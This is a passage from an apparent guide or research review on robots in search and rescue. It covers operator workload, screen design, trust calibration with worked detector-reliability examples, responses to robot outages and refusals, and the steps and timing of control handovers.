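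Other estimates are higher. Aerospace America reports that operators in NASA research on remotely supervising aircraft could focus on only one issue at a time, and quotes a consultant as saying the researchers considered more than four aircraft problematic. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* gives a much higher figure, describing a military study of one person supervising 100 ground and air robots in a city.

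These numbers differ partly because the jobs differ. The supervisor of 100 robots cannot watch 100 camera feeds, so the robots must do most of the observing, whereas a rescue crew often sends in a robot so that a person can see what is there. According to Urban Air Mobility News, another NASA-funded group found that the right ratio also depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role in the operation. A fire service should therefore measure its own alert rate and handling time in an exercise before it accepts a manufacturer's figure.

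### Who watches the video and who speaks to the commander

When two people operate one robot, one person can drive while the other studies the picture. With several robots, the crew has to choose between dividing them up and sharing them all. Gao, Bertuccelli and Cummings (2013), in *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, compared these arrangements using 24 pairs of people, with each pair in charge of 24 robots in a search and rescue task. Pairs that shared all the robots reported a lower workload and talked to each other more, while pairs that divided them drove more by hand.

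In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien let pairs choose whether to share the robots in a similar simulation. Pairs who shared found more victims and marked their positions more accurately, but they also let more victims cross the screen unmarked. Better teams may have preferred to share, so the evidence that sharing helps is stronger for workload than for results. A fire crew is unlikely to run 24 robots with two people. If two people run two or three robots, it seems sensible to let both see the pictures from every robot, even if only one steers.

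The New York fire department separates these jobs further. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) lists an operator, an assistant who monitors safety, a data specialist who manages the feeds, and an officer who interprets the data and speaks to the incident commander. The officer can pass on a conclusion instead of a stream of images, and the commander needs that more than another screen to watch. During a steam leak near Grand Central Station, for example, a four-legged robot and drones helped responders find the exact source, so repair crews knew which parts to order.

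McNabb doesn't compare this team with a smaller one, and adding people also adds work because they have to keep one another informed. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to examine how this coordination makes operations more complex when several operators handle several aircraft.

Crews also have to keep track of each other. After Hurricane Michael struck Florida in October 2018, two drone squads were working in neighbouring areas, and one set its drone to map a region that overlapped the other's. Both drones reached the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and broke off its mission. Murphy, whose organisation took part, could not tell whether the second squad ever noticed. The squad that noticed was the more experienced one, but experience is a weak safeguard here. One person viewing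 both flight plans on one map could have found the overlap before takeoff.

### What the screen should show

Murphy and colleagues recommend that an operator's screen show the camera picture, the state of the robot and its sensors, and, if possible, a map with the robot on it. The camera mainly helps the operator perceive the robot's surroundings, the map helps them understand where the picture comes from, and readings such as battery charge help them foresee what will happen. All of this information is visual, and reviewers of rescue robot screens agreed that operators have too much to look at and are likely to miss something or tire quickly.

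Missing information can be as harmful as clutter. An operator in Robinson and colleagues' search missions said he couldn't tell that a robot's motor had failed until he next checked that robot and saw that it had not moved. He had three robots, so a fault could go unnoticed while he was busy with the other two, and he asked for an alert.

Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026), in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, asked ten mine rescue experts, seven of whom had worked at real mine emergencies, what they would want to see. Nearly all put methane, carbon monoxide and oxygen readings first. They wanted the readings shown against danger limits, with red for danger and green for safe, so that nobody would have to interpret raw numbers under stress. They also wanted the map to look like the mine maps they already used, with roof falls, doors and refuge chambers marked, and they wanted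 to be able to add hazards themselves.

Interviewees disagreed about layout: some wanted one kind of data per screen, while others wanted water, gas and temperature together. Bakzadeh and colleagues suggest letting each user choose. This is reasonable for an operator working alone, but it could confuse a crew, since two people looking at different layouts may not realize they are discussing different things. These preferences come from interviews, and nobody has yet tested whether the resulting screen would make a team more aware of what is happening.

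### When the robot should interrupt

The mine rescuers wanted regular updates and an immediate alert if the robot found a fire, an explosive or a person. One rescuer wanted updates every 10 to 15 minutes, to leave time to think and plan. Others wanted them every 5 minutes during dangerous stages or after every 1,000 feet of progress. Between updates, the screen should show how old the latest information is, because an operator can easily mistake a ten-minute-old gas reading for a current one.

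An alert helps only once someone looks at it. In Robinson and colleagues' missions, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds passed between a robot first detecting an object and the operator looking at the picture when the operator could direct the robots. When the operator had to leave the robots alone, it took 1 minute 8 seconds. Submitting the report then took another 1 minute 41 seconds when the operator could direct the robots, compared with 31 seconds when they could not.

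The first delay is the better evidence that steering slows the review of alerts, because the 35-second difference arose before any correction was possible. The second delay is partly due to the rules, which let operators correct reports only in the directed runs. Nobody had asked the operators to be quick. Since they drove by hand so little, much of the 35-second difference probably came from watching the map, choosing where to send the robots and deciding whether to step in.

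Watching the robots could also distract an operator who was not steering them. After one run in which he could not intervene, an operator said he submitted some reports late "due to being distracted by robots doing cool things". A crew that needs quick responses to possible sightings should assign that task to someone who has no robots to direct.

The robots can also send fewer alerts. Data61 added software that tracked the location of each detection, to keep false alarms from overwhelming its operator in the contest final. This greatly reduced the number of reports. In the invented example above, cutting the alerts from two a minute to one every two minutes raises the number of robots one person can manage from one to three.

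Prompts about where to look have less support. Gao and colleagues tested software that detected when someone had spent too long on one robot and suggested or forced a switch to another. The software did not change overall performance, although suggestions shortened the average task time for pairs of operators who had divided the robots between them.

Sound alerts can reduce how much the crew has to watch the screen, and one of the mine rescuers asked for a beep to get the team's attention instead of a continuous alarm. But at many emergencies, nobody would hear a beep. When Murphy's organisation flew drones at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in 2018, the explosions were deafening and the crews often wore respirators. An urgent alert therefore needs both a sound and a clear signal on the screen.

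### Sago, Crandall Canyon and human error

Two mine disasters show how little information a crew may get from a robot. On 2 January 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) sent in V2, a robot weighing more than 500 kilograms. According to MSHA's *Mine Rescue Robot*, V2 could explore up to 5,000 feet (about 1.5 kilometres) and send its operator video and gas readings through a fibre-optic cable. The miners were about 3 kilometres from the surface, so V2 could not have reached them even if it had worked perfectly.

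Accounts differ on how V2 failed. Murphy and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, say that it got about 700 metres into the mine and became stuck on rails. Bakzadeh and colleagues say that its cable tangled and it lost power within the first 40 feet. They also say that a single operator could not drive this type of robot and keep track of its location at the same time. The earlier account seems more reliable on the distance, because some of the people who wrote it had worked at disasters of that period. The difficulty of doing both tasks alone supports using a larger crew, although neither account shows that poor awareness caused the failure. At the World Trade Center, a tethered robot needed a person just to manage its cable.

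In August 2007, a collapse at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah trapped six miners. A robot built for the job had to enter through a borehole. According to Uncrewed Systems, it had to slide down a pile of drilling waste and cross groundwater mixed with drilling fluid. Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* reports that it travelled about seven feet across the mine floor. Its cameras showed hanging wire mesh and piles of rock and mud, from which the rescuers learned very little about the miners.

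The crew then left the robot in the borehole overnight. By morning the hole had shifted, and the robot was permanently stuck 52 feet below the surface. The crew knew the mountain was still moving, so they arguably should have foreseen this, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Bakzadeh and colleagues attribute the failure of a robot at the same mine to unstable ground and dust on its sensors. Murphy told Scientific American that cameras and sensors should sit higher on such robots so that debris is less likely to block them, and that exhausted crews could not be expected to make up for a machine's shortcomings.

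Most robot deployments succeed, but Murphy attributes over half of the failures to human error. Robinson and colleagues repeat the figure as the share of failures to which operators contribute. The figure doesn't mean that operators simply weren't paying attention, and Murphy and colleagues also count design mistakes as human error.

Some errors at Kilauea illustrate this kind of failure. One night, a crew had to fly the same mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its pictures properly on the first two flights. The next day, a drone hovered instead of climbing to take photographs. Its pilot could see that it was hovering but needed time to find the cause, an altitude limit left in the settings from an earlier flight. Murphy attributes both errors to lack of sleep.

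### Why more autonomy can lower awareness

When a robot chooses its own route through three doorways, its operator has to reconstruct that route from a map, whereas an operator who had steered it would already know roughly where it was. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) warn in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* that autonomy can reduce people's awareness and attention and add to their work.

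In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, thirty pairs of people each had 25 minutes to search an office building with 24 robots. Half of the pairs set points for the robots to drive to, while the others had robots that planned their own routes. Automation helped overall. The self-guided robots covered 14% more ground, and their teams found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3 for the other teams. In the teams that set the points themselves, about four of the 24 robots never received any instructions.

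But the teams with self-guided robots also let victims pass out of a camera's view unmarked far more often, an average of 70 times against 43 for teams that chose where to send their robots. After selecting a robot, they took about 69% longer to mark a victim. They had to stop the robot, look at the map and work out where it was, while people who had sent it there probably already had a better idea. Robots that hardly ever stop will pass more victims, which explains some of the misses but perhaps not all, since the area covered grew by much less than the number of misses. The teams with self-guided robots were more accurate in placing the victims they did mark.

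A crew that wants the extra coverage therefore has to keep whoever watches the pictures from being distracted. A dedicated pilot helps, even when the robot drives itself, by following its position and dealing with problems so the other person can keep looking for victims. The pilot's attention may drift when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Asking the pilot for the robot's position and next move at fixed intervals would give them a reason to keep track.

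The screen can also help by showing operators where the robot is about to go. In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, a line on the map showed the route the software had planned. Whenever control passed between person and software, the system sounded the alarm that aircraft use when an autopilot disconnects, announced the new setting in synthetic speech and displayed it on the screen. Operators' ratings of how well they and the robot understood each other rose with practice, particularly when the software could also switch control. However, every participant had the same alerts, so the experiment does not show how much the alerts contributed.

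### Signs that awareness has been lost

People who have lost track of a robot often don't realise it. After one run in an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, an operator could say only that, as far as he knew, no robot had been in danger. Someone else on the crew should watch for the signs below. If one appears, the crew should hold the robot if it is safe to do so, and the operator should work out what has happened before sending it any farther.

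- The operator cannot say straight away where the robot is, which way it is facing and what it will do next.
- A robot has stopped, and nobody knows when or why.
- Unanswered alerts are piling up, or the operator is dismissing them without looking at the pictures.
- A drone or robot turns up somewhere the crew did not expect it.
- The operator stops answering the radio, or gives the commander the same report as ten minutes ago.
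- The crew is relying on a picture, map or gas reading without knowing how old it is.
- The crew repeats a procedure that has just failed, without knowing what went wrong the first time.

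## Matching trust to what the robot can do

Even when a crew knows where its robot is and what it has reported, the crew must still decide whether to act on the report. If the robot marks a flat as empty, the commander can move the search team to the next floor or send someone in to check. Moving on may leave a person behind if the robot is wrong, but checking may delay the team in reaching someone upstairs who urgently needs help.

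### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Someone who trusts a robot expects it to do its job and stands to lose something if it does not. A crew relies on a robot when it leaves a task to the robot or acts on the robot's reports.

How much people rely on a robot often doesn't match how much they trust it. One of the mine rescuers whom Bakzadeh and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep control of the robot "unless I'm desperate", so in a bad enough situation this person would rely on a robot without trusting it. An operator may also trust a drone but fly it by hand because the service's rules require it.

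*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) divides trust in a robot into capability (it can do the task), predictability (it does the task the same way each time) and integrity (it works towards the team's goals). Most of the people interviewed for the study thought capability mattered most. About a quarter chose integrity, partly because they feared that a robot's goals might not match people's.

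Trust in a robot is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Overtrust is relying on it more than that, and undertrust is relying on it less. Suppose a drone spots nearly everyone in an open field but only half of the people under trees. The same crew could overtrust the drone by accepting "nobody found" for the woods and undertrust it by searching the whole field again on foot.

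Whether trust is calibrated depends on how reliable the robot is. We don't know how reliable the robots' autonomous functions were at Fukushima, so we can't tell whether the managers there trusted them too little.

Trust in a robot should match what it can do, rather than simply be high. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of 2 to 10 members. Teams with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust of any scenario (73.2) and the lowest task success (33.4%). The scenario with the lowest trust (38.2) had the highest productivity. The model matched the size of published effects in only four of eight categories, so these figures illustrate the problem more than they prove it. Kalluri calls the gap between trust and capability "calibration error" and treats it as a separate measure from the level of trust.

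Responders may meet a robot for the first time at the incident. They then have only swift trust, the provisional trust that temporary groups need when they must work together quickly, with no shared history and little prospect of working together again (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021, *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*). They have to judge the robot by its reputation and appearance, which don't show whether it can find a gas leak. In Milivojevic and colleagues' experiment, one person reasoned that a university would not have brought a machine it expected to fail. Another thought the robots looked like well-made little Mars rovers, and a third dismissed them as toys.

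### How far to rely on an alarm and on a "clear"

A robot can also deserve different reliance for different messages. Suppose one searches rooms with a detector that finds 90% of victims and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty rooms, and that 2% of the rooms hold a victim. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 rooms:

- 20 rooms hold a victim. The detector raises an alarm in 18 of them and misses 2.
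- 980 rooms are empty. The detector raises a false alarm in 49 and correctly reports 931 as clear.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are true, or about 27%. Of the 933 "clear" messages, 2 are wrong, or about one in 470.

A crew that has heard that a robot "finds 90% of victims" may expect nine in ten of its alarms to be real. After three false alarms in a row, the crew may ignore the fourth. That would be undertrust, because a responder who checks every alarm finds a victim in about one room in four, compared with about one in 50 without the robot.

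A "clear" from the detector lowers the chance that a room holds a victim from 1 in 50 to 1 in 470, which justifies searching that room after the others but not skipping it. In a building with 100 rooms marked clear, there is an 18% chance that the detector has missed at least one person (1 − 0.998^100). Sending the same robot round again may not help much, because dust that hid a victim the first time will probably still be covering them.

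Both figures also depend on how many people are in the building:

| Rooms that hold a victim | Alarms that are true | "Clear" messages that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (an office block at night) | 3% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 2% (the example above) | 27% | 1 in 470 |
| 20% (a full hotel at night) | 82% | 1 in 39 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A crew that learned to ignore its alarms in nearly empty buildings would be badly wrong to ignore them in the hotel.

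### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from what people do.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How people rate the robot, for example how often they expect it to make errors | Changes during the mission; people also read the questions differently |
| Overrides | How often the operator corrects the robot or takes over | The reason: an operator may leave a robot alone out of trust, because of other work, or because its mistake went unnoticed |
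| Delegation | Which tasks people give the robot when they could do them themselves | Workload: busy people may hand tasks to a robot they distrust |
| Movement | How close people stay to the robot and how well their pace matches its pace | The layout of the place, which also decides who walks near whom |

Several of the experiments below use the same 14-item questionnaire, which gives a score from 0 to 100%. Webb and Hunt rule out survey questions during a real mission because responders would not welcome the interruption.

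*Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* (Gabrecht, 2016) shows the problem with counting overrides and delegated tasks. When the search task was more complex, people let the robot find more of the targets and missed more of its errors. Counting only the delegated targets might have suggested that trust had risen. Gabrecht recommends also recording how well the operator thought the robot performed, because people who haven't noticed a robot's mistakes cannot tell whether it is reliable.

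Sensors on the body can track brain activity, heart rate, sweating and gaze, but a crew that forms at the scene is unlikely to be wearing any. The signals are also ambiguous. Webb and Hunt note that people may look at something for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. In *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022) propose combining several such signs, including gaze and reaction time, without disturbing the operator. They work with the professional fire brigade in Graz, Austria, and planned to test the method on experienced rescue operators.

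### Two robots that stopped answering

In December 2023, 22 people in Bristol each searched a space of about 200 square metres with two small wheeled robots. Milivojevic and colleagues describe the experiment, as does *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024). Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer, and one was a firefighter who had been an incident commander. They had to imagine checking a building for gas leaks after a fire. Each participant scanned ten codes that stood for gas pipes. Five of the codes revealed damage that only a robot could inspect, so the participant had to call one over. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots, and no participant suspected it.

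For half of the participants, the robots did not respond to calls from the third minute to the sixth. These participants' tablets showed "Possible communications problem", then "Robot is unavailable" whenever they called. The robots then worked normally again.

After the mission, trust averaged 60.5% among people who had experienced the outage and 81.1% among the others, a statistically significant difference. Trust in the outage group had fallen from 73.3%, but that fall was not significant, and part of the final gap came from a rise in trust in the other group. The experiment therefore shows that the outage left people less trusting than they would otherwise have been, but it doesn't show clearly how much trust they lost.

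People who experienced the outage trusted the robots less but relied on them almost as much, probably because nobody could inspect the damaged pipes any other way. They completed an average of 4.4 joint inspections, compared with 4.9 for the others, and the difference was not significant. They also sent far more messages, about 35 compared with 12.

In the interviews, participants explained the same silence from the robots in different ways. Some took it for a signal fault, while others thought the robots must be doing something more important, or found them rude and selfish. One person first assumed a technical problem but started to doubt the robots' integrity after the third or fourth failed call. Webb and colleagues point out that people may have lost trust in the radio link rather than the robots, and the questionnaire could not separate the two. A crew needs to know which one people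 distrust, because the crew can fix a bad link by moving an antenna or a relay.

Some of the lost trust that Milivojevic and colleagues treat as damage to repair looks like good calibration. The robots had been useless for three minutes of a mission that lasted eight and a half minutes on average. One participant would go back only to "half trust" because the robot could suddenly cut out for a long time. That was sensible, and a message that restored this person's full trust would have done harm.

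Participants had weaker grounds for other judgements. They worked more with the robot that carried a blue flag, and 14 of the 22 said they chose whichever robot was closer. The blue-flagged robot was usually closer because it circled the room in the same direction that most people walked to reach the practice codes. Some participants also thought one robot was much faster, although the two had identical hardware.

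Webb and colleagues then tested whether movement could reveal a loss of trust. They compared each person's walking speed with the speed of any robot within two metres. In the group that had the outage, people whose speed matched the blue robot's less well afterwards also tended to report a greater loss of trust (a correlation of −0.65). The correlation for the red robot was weaker (−0.42) and not significant, and the group without an outage showed no significant link. Only ten people from the outage group had usable data, and some of them may have needed time to readjust to a robot's speed after three minutes apart, whether or not they trusted it less.

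### Refusals with and without a reason

A robot may also turn down a request for a good reason that the person asking cannot see. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes. They put out some fires alone and needed a robot teammate for others. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called, because it was helping someone leave the building. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy". The other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. In both versions, it came back after 30 seconds and the game continued in the same way.

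The game asked players at intervals how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups, so the explanation did little at the time. It seems to have helped later, once the robot was cooperating again. Players who had read the reason almost returned to their earlier level of trust, and the two groups differed significantly at the end.

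The longer questionnaire gives much weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group without a reason and by 5.79 points in the group with one. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The message without a reason, "I'm busy", was also curt, and a polite refusal might have done nearly as well as an explanation. Players had to use the robot for some fires, so the game doesn't show whether an explanation would keep a crew from abandoning a robot.

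Evidence is mixed on whether a robot's explanations improve task performance. In Gabrecht's experiments, people judged a robot more competent and less prone to malfunction when it explained itself, but the team performed no better. Frering and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group in which explaining why a robot's motion planning had failed improved trust and task performance. The content of the explanation may account for the difference. An operator who learns that a fallen shelf is blocking the robot's path can send it another way, whereas a fuller account of what the robot is doing may give the operator nothing to act on.

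Apologies, promises and denials have also had mixed results, and no method has proved clearly best. Webb and Hunt report from a review of the research that apologies work better soon after the failure and that explanations work less well after a serious one.

### Letting the robot lead first

A person's first experience with a robot may shape how many errors they expect from it later. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) gave 25 people from their university campus three minutes to deal with a simulated emergency on an oil rig. Each participant directed a team of remote robots through a talking robot assistant. Everyone did the task twice. In one round the assistant proposed which robots to send and the participant agreed, and in the other the participant chose the robots and their destinations. Half began with each version.

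The amount of control people had did not significantly affect their overall trust, but the order in which they experienced the different levels of control significantly affected their answers to one questionnaire item. People who let the assistant lead first expected it to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for people who first took charge themselves. Hastie and colleagues suggest that the assistant had shown beginners what a successful response looked like, and that experts might prefer to keep control throughout.

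This is thin evidence that handing over control raises trust. The questionnaire had 14 items, and 14 separate, independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time. Even if the effect is real, it may be undesirable, because the order of the rounds gave people no information about how often the assistant would fail, yet one group expected twice as many errors as the other. A fire service that introduces a robot with a smooth demonstration may lead people to trust it too much before the first call-out.

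### What responders say they need

Most of the people in these experiments were not responders, and responders tend to be more demanding. For *Firefighting with Drone Assistance* (2025), Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues interviewed 15 firefighting professionals in Thailand. Their *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, which draws on those interviews and on field trials, reports that firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to the drone's own messages. A coordinator explained that the automatic alerts were sometimes ambiguous, so the team asked a human pilot to confirm them before acting.

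The form of the message mattered as well. Firefighters in the trials could easily interpret lights on a drone, but spoken messages often added to information overload. One firefighter said an automated audio alert "might omit crucial context" and preferred a call from a person. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) also reports two field trials of a drone system that used sound, lights and a screen. Boonyard and colleagues cite it for the same warning about audio.

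This preference for a human go-between comes partly from distrust, but it is also practical. In the detector example, three in four alarms are false, and a pilot who looks at the picture can discard many of them before anyone climbs a staircase. However, the firefighters then depend on how well the pilot's trust in the detector is calibrated. If the pilot starts dismissing alarms without looking, the firefighters may not respond to real ones.

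The mine rescuers in Bakzadeh and colleagues' interviews wanted proof before they would trust a robot. One asked to see the trials and check that the results were accurate, and another would accept a robot once it had a history of successful missions. They had reasons for caution beyond the failures at Sago and Crandall Canyon. At the Beaconsfield mine in Australia in 2006, the tunnels were too tight and irregular for a robot to be useful. The Numbat, a mine robot, failed in testing after poor light and unfamiliar ground overloaded its operator.

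One rescuer trusted nothing electronic and would not accept even a 1% failure rate. Whether that is undertrust depends on the task and the alternative. If a false "safe" reading would send six people into poisonous air, one failure in a hundred is far too many. But refusing a robot over that failure rate would put a rescuer in more danger if the robot only takes a first look down a tunnel the rescuer would otherwise enter blind. Gabrecht's results partly support the sceptics, because only a robot with an average reliability of 97% significantly improved the team's performance and saved time compared with driving by hand. She considered such reliability out of reach in 2016.

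Another rescuer's rule was "data—yes, decision-making—no". A crew could apply this to the detector by treating an alarm as data, because somebody goes to check it, and a "clear" as a decision if the crew skips the room because of it.

### Monitoring and adjusting trust during a mission

Webb and Hunt propose that a team's software should track trust throughout the mission and respond when it no longer suits the work. They aim for trust that is good enough for the next task, which they call "satisficing" trust. Their loop runs roughly as follows:

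1. The software collects signs of trust, such as overrides, delegated tasks, and how close people stay to the robot.
2. It estimates from these signs how likely it is that each person trusts the robot. Each robot would keep one estimate of its teammates' trust in it and another of how far it can depend on them.
3. It compares the estimate with the trust that the next task requires.
4. If the two don't match, the robot or the crew acts. An explanation may raise trust, and a warning about the robot's limits may lower it. The crew can also reduce the trust that the task requires by giving a person more control.

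The best argument for the loop is that trust can change quickly. In the firefighting game, average trust fell by almost half after a single curt message. A questionnaire before the mission cannot detect such a drop, and a commander managing a fire may stop using a robot that still works. The robot's software may also detect a problem, such as dust on a sensor, before the operator does. A warning would then reduce reliance just as reliability dropped, which no briefing could do. Frering and colleagues planned a similar system, in which the robot would estimate its reliability for each skill, show the estimate to the operator, and trigger or recommend a lower level of autonomy when a task was too hard for it. Handing a decision to a person also works without persuading anyone to change how much they trust the robot.

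The signs of trust are weak, however, and weak signs lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the software starts with a 20% chance that the operator distrusts the robot. Operators who distrust a robot override it often in 60% of missions, while those who trust it do so in 20%, because the ground is difficult. (These numbers are invented too.) After a mission with many overrides, the chance of distrust is:

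(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 = 43%

The operator probably still trusts the robot and is steering it round real obstacles. If the robot explained itself now, it would more often than not interrupt someone doing the job properly. More signs would improve the estimate if each gave the software new information, but movement and distance, for instance, both depend on the layout of the building. Webb and Hunt accept that the evidence for these measures needs more research.

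A more serious worry is that a robot could raise trust without becoming more reliable. The robot in the firefighting game behaved identically for both groups, and only its message differed. The message was true, but the players could not check it, and a false one might have worked just as well. Webb and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Blaming an outside cause restored trust best. A manufacturer that chose its robot's messages only for their effect on trust would therefore have the robot blame outside causes even when the robot itself was at fault. Too much trust can be dangerous, and people in mock evacuations have followed faulty robots.

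Webb and Hunt partly meet this objection, because their loop can lower trust as well as raise it. But the software can lower trust only when it detects that the robot has become unreliable, and a detector gives no sign when it misses a victim. The robot would then keep encouraging the crew to trust it when they should trust it less. The proposal is an outline, and nobody has yet shown that the whole loop helps a rescue team. Until someone does, it is worth using the parts that give the crew true information or hand control to a person, but not those that only reassure people.

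### What a crew can do

Before a mission, a crew can test how well its trust matches the robot's ability without special equipment. Each member writes down how many of 20 rooms the robot will judge correctly, and the robot then searches 20 rooms with known contents. Comparing each guess with the result shows who expects too much or too little. Twenty rooms can correct a wild guess, but estimating the robot's reliability takes many more. The trial should include conditions in which the robot fails, such as thick smoke or a mannequin under a blanket, and the crew should count missed victims and false alarms separately. Webb and Hunt also recommend teaching people how a robot makes its decisions and where it may fail.

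A crew that gets an unfamiliar robot at the scene has no time for this, but it can ask the robot's owner for records of similar missions and watch the robot do a short piece of the actual task. The crew should then start the robot on work that somebody can easily check.

During the mission, the operator should make clear how certain the robot's reports are. "Possible victim in room 12, I'm checking the picture" is more useful to a commander than "victim in room 12", and "nothing detected" is safer than "clear". If the robot stops responding, the operator should tell everyone whether the link or the robot has failed, if known, what the robot will do in the meantime, and when to try again. The people in Bristol had none of this information, and some of them kept pressing the button. When the robot starts responding again, an easily checked task will show whether it is working properly.

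A team member should speak up when conditions change. Once the robot enters dust, the team should rely less on a detector that did well in clean corridors, even if it has not yet made a mistake in the dust. If the operator keeps taking over from a robot that is doing well, a teammate can ask why, because the operator may have seen a hazard that the others have not.

Webb and Hunt suggest using the logs after the mission to simulate what would have happened if people had acted differently. A crew without simulation software can review each override and ask what the robot was about to do. It can also compare each alarm and each "clear" with what searchers found in the room, and ask the operator which of the robot's errors they noticed at the time. If the robot missed two people and the operator thought it had missed none, the crew should have a person check those searches next time, even if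 the robot seemed to do well.

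## Handing control between operator and robot

When a crew stops relying on a robot for part of a task, a person has to take over that part mid-mission and may later want to give it back. Each change is a handover of control. Handovers are risky because for a few seconds nobody may be steering, or a person and the software may both be trying to steer. The same problems can occur when one operator relieves another.

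### The steps of a handover

A handover takes five steps. A person or the robot's software notices that control should change, then signals it. Whoever is about to take control learns what is going on. Everyone involved then confirms who has control, and somebody watches the first moments closely in case whoever took over has misunderstood the situation. A takeover request, the robot's signal that a person should take control, covers only the second step.

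| Step | Robot to operator | Operator to robot | Operator to operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | The software detects that the robot is stuck, or the operator sees it heading for a hazard | The operator has to answer the radio or mark up a plan | The operator is tired, or the shift is ending |
| Signal it | The robot sends a takeover request with the reason | The operator selects the new level of autonomy | The operator asks for relief |
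| Restore the receiver's awareness | The operator finds the robot on the map and checks which way it faces and where it was going | The operator sets the current goal and marks hazards that are missing from the robot's map | The outgoing operator describes position, battery, radio link, open alerts and next move; the new one repeats them |
| Confirm who has control | The operator presses a button, and the screen shows manual control | The screen shows autonomous control and the planned route | Both say aloud who has control |
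| Watch the first moments | The operator makes one short, slow movement and checks that the picture follows | The operator watches the robot start along the planned route | The outgoing operator stays for a few minutes |

The third step is easy to skip when an operator gives control back to a robot. Suppose an operator takes over to steer round a hole in a cellar floor and then switches the robot back to driving itself. If the hole is not on the robot's map and its laser beam passes over it, the robot may turn round and drive into the hole on its way to a goal the operator set ten minutes earlier. The operator needs to mark the hole and set the goal again before handing back control.

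One operator should hand control to another while the robot is standing still or the drone is hovering, if the situation allows. Pilots who share an aircraft use fixed phrases to say who is flying, and robot crews can easily do the same. The new operator should also tell the incident commander about the change, because the commander will otherwise keep calling the previous operator.

Operators also take control when they don't need to. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot to Human* describes an exercise in Montelibretti, Italy, in which teams of firefighters sent a robot into a smoke-filled road tunnel. The robot could get through the wreckage by itself while people watched the video for victims, but the firefighters usually took manual control once it was a few metres inside. The person driving spoke at a higher pitch, a sign of stress, and members of some teams interfered with each other's radio messages.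 Geert-Jan Kruijff, an artificial intelligence expert who advised on the exercise, thought the drivers might have improved the robot's performance but should have concentrated on finding victims. The article also reports that an operator at Fukushima who refused to use autonomous navigation tangled the robot in its own network cable.

### How much time a handover needs

A takeover request is useful only if it comes early enough. The condition is:

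time to the hazard > detection + link delay + orientation + stopping

Detection is the time the software needs to recognise the hazard. Link delay is the time the request takes to reach the operator plus the time the command takes to reach the robot. Orientation is the time the operator takes to look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. Stopping is the time from the command's arrival until the robot stands still.

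Suppose a robot is 5 metres from a drop. At 0.4 metres a second, the top speed of the robot in the experiments described below, it reaches the edge in 12.5 seconds. At 0.8 metres a second, it takes 6.25 seconds. Assume, using invented times, that detection takes 1 second, the link 1 second, orientation 6 seconds and stopping 1 second, a total of 9 seconds.

| Situation | Time to the drop | Time needed | Result | Shortest distance at which the request still works |
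|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 12.5 s | 9 s | 3.5 s to spare | 3.6 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.25 s | 9 s | 2.75 s too late | 7.2 m |
| 0.4 m/s, but the operator is on the radio and needs 11 s to get oriented | 12.5 s | 14 s | 1.5 s too late | 5.6 m |
| 0.8 m/s, but the robot halves its speed once it detects the drop | 11.5 s | 9 s | 2.5 s to spare | 4.0 m |

Orientation takes the most time and varies most from one moment to the next. A crew can't do much about an operator who is busy on the radio, but it can set a lower top speed or have the robot slow down whenever it requests help. Stopping the robot removes the deadline unless the hazard itself moves, as a fire does. The crew must decide separately what the robot should do if nobody answers. If the software cannot recognise a drop, the operator has to notice it on the screen, and that alone could use up the 12.5 seconds.

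Research on cars offers a way to measure handover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such research, defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the system stops driving. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation, so a short takeover time does not prove that the driver was ready.

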